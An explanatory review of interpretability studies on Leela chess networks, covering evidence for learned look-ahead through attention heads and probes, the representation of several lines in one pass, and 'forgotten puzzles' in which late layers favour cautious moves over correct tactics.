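If the third move's square influences the first move, some part of the network must carry information between them. An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares, which control how much information passes from one square to another. When the researchers patched the output of one head at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

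They then set this single entry to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had much less effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries, so it is remarkable that one can matter this much, although an effect this large occurred in only a minority of puzzles.

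Other heads follow the way pieces move. In a "knight head", for example, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues inspected examples and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after the third move.

To test this, they took puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move and cut the flow of information out of the third move's target square, but only in heads for the type of piece that moves there. For example, if a rook goes to h4, they cut the connections from h4 in the rook heads. They left the connection to the rook's source square so the network could still represent the move. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting connections in the heads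 for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

These controls make it unlikely that the network simply broke down. But rook heads also carry information about the current board, such as which squares another rook already attacks, and the cut would remove some of that too. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that the piece-movement heads probably have many simpler uses.

### Reading the third move with a probe

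The researchers modelled their probe on L12H12. It compares the activations at the first move's target, t₁, with those at each candidate square y, and gives y the score

h_y · (UᵀV h_t₁) + c

Here h_y and h_t₁ are the vectors of 768 activations at the two squares, and training fits the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe predicts the square with the highest score as the third move's target. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from. Training used 70% of the puzzles, and testing used the rest.

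Probe accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe this as the accuracy for predicting the third move, but in their layer-by-layer results it is the accuracy for the target square alone. As the usual control, the same probe was run on a randomly initialised copy of Leela and reached only 15%.

That baseline is rather easy to beat. A trained network encodes many facts about a position, such as which squares are weak and which pieces are defended, and a probe could combine some of them to make a good guess about where the next attack will land. A stricter baseline would be a trained network that encodes such facts but fails these puzzles. If the probe predicted the third move nearly as well from that network, its success on Leela would be weak evidence about how Leela solves them.

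### Does this establish look-ahead?

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead and that Leela solved, so these are not typical positions. The researchers describe their findings as an existence proof and do not claim that the network looks ahead everywhere.

The filters also favoured puzzles in which the first and second moves have the same target square, typically because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In the remaining 17%, nearly 4,000 puzzles, the effects were weaker, though most kept the same general pattern. The finding about L12H12 did not hold there, because cutting its other 4,095 entries did more damage than cutting the one from the third move's target to the first's. This head may therefore be part of a mechanism for sacrifices rather than a general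 route from future moves to present ones.

None of these experiments rules out the possibility that the network has learned a pattern in which a certain square becomes fatal if a defender has to leave. Such a pattern would make h4 important and let a probe find it, without the network ever computing the board after the second move. Using the pattern would still count as look-ahead in the broad sense, but it would be a much more limited ability than imagining one position after another.

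Comparing each corrupted position with its nearly identical original also tests whether a network acts on a line it represents. When the winning move stops working, Leela's probability for it falls from at least 50% to less than 10%, so its choice depends on the line in these pairs. But the researchers selected the pairs because Leela's choice changed, so the pairs can't show how often Leela would still choose a move that had stopped working.

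Even reliable look-ahead along one line would not be search, and Jenner and colleagues say that they did not test whether Leela compares lines.

### Up to seven moves

Cruz (2025) studied the same fine-tuned network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. He counts moves the same way, so a seven-move line contains four by the solver and three by the opponent.

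He sorted puzzles by the pattern of their target squares, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice on g6 followed by mate on h4 is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. A puzzle whose three moves all land on different squares is a 123 puzzle. This separates cases that Jenner and colleagues had mostly averaged together.

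The network's behaviour depended heavily on the pattern. L12H12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles, with an average effect of 0.73 when he patched it. For 111 puzzles, two heads in layer 11 mattered more, and for 122 and 123 puzzles no single head had a strong effect. The importance of the fifth move's square varied too:

| Pattern | What happens before the fifth move | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
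|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent replies on the solver's target square both times | Strong |
| 11234 | The opponent does so only the first time | Moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent does so the first time, and the fourth and fifth moves share a square | Weak |

Cruz suggests that the network responds to short patterns wherever they occur in a line. A reply on the solver's target square followed by a move elsewhere seems to engage L12H12 whether the pattern spans moves one to three or three to five. He takes this as a sign of a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each point in time. The same result would also fit a network that joins short memorised fragments, and he concedes that his experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

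The evidence for the seventh move is thin. Cruz divided his 2,200 seven-move puzzles among many patterns. For puzzles with the pattern 1123456, a probe for the seventh move's target was more accurate than the same probe on a random network, but its accuracy was low. "Up to seven moves ahead" therefore means that he could still detect some information at that distance, not that the network reliably works out seven-move lines.

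Probes found information about the opponent's replies, the second and fourth moves in the line, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from those of the solver's moves. The network may store the replies in a more distributed way, or it may use a set of threats by the solver without representing a full exchange of moves.

Miłosz and colleagues measured the length of the forced mates that BT4, a newer Leela network, can play without search. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the network's top choice preserved the forced mate at every step. A "mate in four" takes four moves by the winning side, so the line has seven half-moves.

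| Forced mate in | Whole line correct | First move correct (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

A longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong, so the second column exaggerates how quickly its look-ahead weakens with depth. To allow for this, the last column gives estimates of how often the network finds the first move alone. Each estimate is a figure from the second column divided by the one above it, which assumes that a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after the right first move. By these estimates, the first move gets harder to find as the mate gets longer, but there is no sudden drop that would mark a fixed horizon. The network may also find the first move of a long mate without representing how the mate ends, since the first move is often a promising check.

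### One line or several

Cruz tested whether the network takes account of more than one line. He selected 609 positions with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gave about equal probability. Each move had its own follow-up, and the first and third moves of the two lines landed on four different squares. He patched these squares one at a time.

As expected, patching the square of first move B made move A more likely. Patching the target of B's third move often made first move A more likely too, and the same held with A and B swapped. L12H12 appeared to carry information from each third move only to the first move of the same line.

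This is the best evidence that the network represents several lines in one pass, but it does not show that the network compares them internally. The output layer turns scores into probabilities that must add up to 1. Suppose moves A and B both have a score of 2 and all other moves have negligible probability, so A and B each have a probability of 50%. If patching lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 73%, although A's score has not changed. Two independent calculations would therefore produce the result Cruz found.

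A simple search may only need to score each line separately and compare the scores at the end. AlphaZero's search also computes separate statistics for each move and compares them at the end. We don't know whether the scores inside Leela measure how good each line's outcome would be, or only how closely each line resembles a successful tactic. To find out, a researcher could take positions where both follow-ups are possible, vary how much one of them wins, and see whether the score of its first move changes accordingly.

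Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found more signs of parallel computation in BT4. They approximated each part of the network with sparse, more readable features, somewhat as a sparse autoencoder does for activations. They then measured the overlap between the 100 features that most affected each of the network's top two moves in a position, dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% for random sets. In positions where one move ranked clearly first, the overlap was only 1.63%. Switching off a feature in those positions changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but features for the other move by only 1.8%.

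So the calculations for rival moves seem to be largely separate. However, Leela computes each move's score from that move's start and end squares, and a network that used no future information might also develop separate features for moves in different parts of the board. In one example from BT4, Lin and colleagues report recovering the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described. This is encouraging because the network and method are both different, but one example does not replicate the results on 22,500 puzzles.

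### Solutions that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at puzzles it failed to solve. They used a *logit lens*, which shows what the network would play if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The lens sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeps the steps that rescale the activations, and passes the result to the ordinary output layers.

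The intermediate policies can play chess, and they get stronger in later layers. In a tournament between them, the policy read directly from the input had an Elo rating of 351, the one after layer 10 had 1082, the one after the second-to-last layer had 1670, and the full network had 2268. The early policies give more weight to simple captures, and checks become more prominent in later layers.

In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They applied the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability of at least 50% once it was shown the earlier ones, so it could play the rest of the winning line. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6%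 end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

One obvious explanation is that the look-ahead failed and the intermediate layer chose the right move by luck. Another is that the look-ahead worked but something else overrode it. Luck is a serious possibility because 87.3% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice and most of the solutions are checks or captures. A layer that simply favored checks would solve some of them without looking ahead.

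Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main tests on the forgotten puzzles. If look-ahead had failed, the third move's square should be unimportant, L12H12 should have nothing useful to carry, and a probe should be unable to read the follow-up. Instead, they found that:

- Patching the third move's target in the middle and late layers had an unusually large effect on the correct move's remaining probability, as it does in solved puzzles, though the effect was somewhat smaller.
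- Cutting the single entry in L12H12 lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of the puzzles, it had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 entries together.
- The probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on a random network were also less accurate on forgotten puzzles.

In one mate-in-two position, the final output gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8%, and cutting the entry reduced this to 1.0%, so some of the 5.8% came from the look-ahead. Cruz likewise found that L12H12 could carry information along the best line when Leela did not choose that line's first move.

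These averages show that look-ahead is present in many forgotten puzzles, though perhaps not in all. Look-ahead was also not always the reason the correct move ranked first. Among puzzles with detectable look-ahead where the second-to-last layer ranked the correct move first, cutting the entry removed it from first place in 29.9% of cases. In the others, different heads or simpler heuristics were enough to keep it there.

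In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward part must have demoted it. These cases are hard to explain as a failure to calculate, because the network had already found the correct move.

### A preference for safety

In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead of the solution. To see whether it had become more cautious, Sandmann and colleagues took components of Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety and threats, and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them. Earlier layers favoured moves that endangered the opponent's king or created threats. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

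To test this preference, they calculated the direction in the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it at the second-to-last layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the network's solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. They chose the strength of the change on half of the puzzles and measured its effect on the other half. Random directions had much less effect. The change also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

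This is good evidence that a preference for safety can suppress a correct tactical move, but weaker evidence that the intervention specifically restores look-ahead that the network had suppressed. On the general set, the strongest version solved 519 new puzzles and failed 129 that had been solved before. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that *no* layer had solved, which implies that roughly 280 of the 519 were forgotten puzzles and 240 were not. Reducing the network's preference for safety seems to help with puzzles generally, perhaps because their solutions are often sacrifices or forcing moves.

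For the same reason, the results do not show that the network is too cautious in ordinary play. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of BT4 only on puzzles, its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points. The final layer also improves far more moves than it spoils, since the full network was about 600 Elo points stronger than the second-to-last layer in the tournament of intermediate policies.

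Sandmann and colleagues also asked whether training had taught the network to prefer the wrong moves. On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search that provides the network's training targets gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The network's caution is probably a habit that works in most positions and carries over to some where it doesn't.

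The newer BT4 network has similar blind spots. In one position that Lin and colleagues analysed, White can give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network assigns this move a probability of only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. Switching off a feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. The pawn defends the queen but has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network gives too much weight to such defensive facts, which makes it less likely to move the queen.

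Miłosz and colleagues found that when BT4 fails a puzzle, the solution is its second choice 71% of the time. They suspect the late preference for safety is partly responsible, and that training on the results of games could move such solutions back to first place. Their own training did recover some near misses, but no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. But a network that was merely unsure between two moves would produce the same 71% figure, so a high rank alone doesn't show that an earlier layer had found the move.

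### Predicting a move from a decoded line

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles where Leela plays the winning line, so decoding that line predicts Leela's move perfectly. The forgotten puzzles show that this doesn't hold in general. If the probe reads the third move in 90% of the 23,601 solved puzzles and 79% of the 8,648 forgotten ones, it succeeds in about 28,000 puzzles, and in nearly a quarter of those the network plays a different line.

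This fraction is only a rough guide, because it leaves out ordinary positions and puzzles that no layer solved. It probably also understates the practical difficulty. The probe needs the target square of the first move, which a researcher normally takes from Leela's output. In a forgotten puzzle, the output gives the wrong move, so a researcher who didn't already know the solution would have to try the probe on every plausible first move. The researcher would then have several decoded lines and couldn't tell from the lines alone which one the network will follow.

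The prediction would have to account for whatever competes with the look-ahead, such as the final layer's bias toward cautious moves. A fair test would select positions without regard to what Leela plays in them, decode its candidate lines before looking at the output, and count how often the predicted move matches the one played. The baseline would be how often the second-to-last layer's top-ranked move matches, since reading off that move is much easier than decoding a plan.
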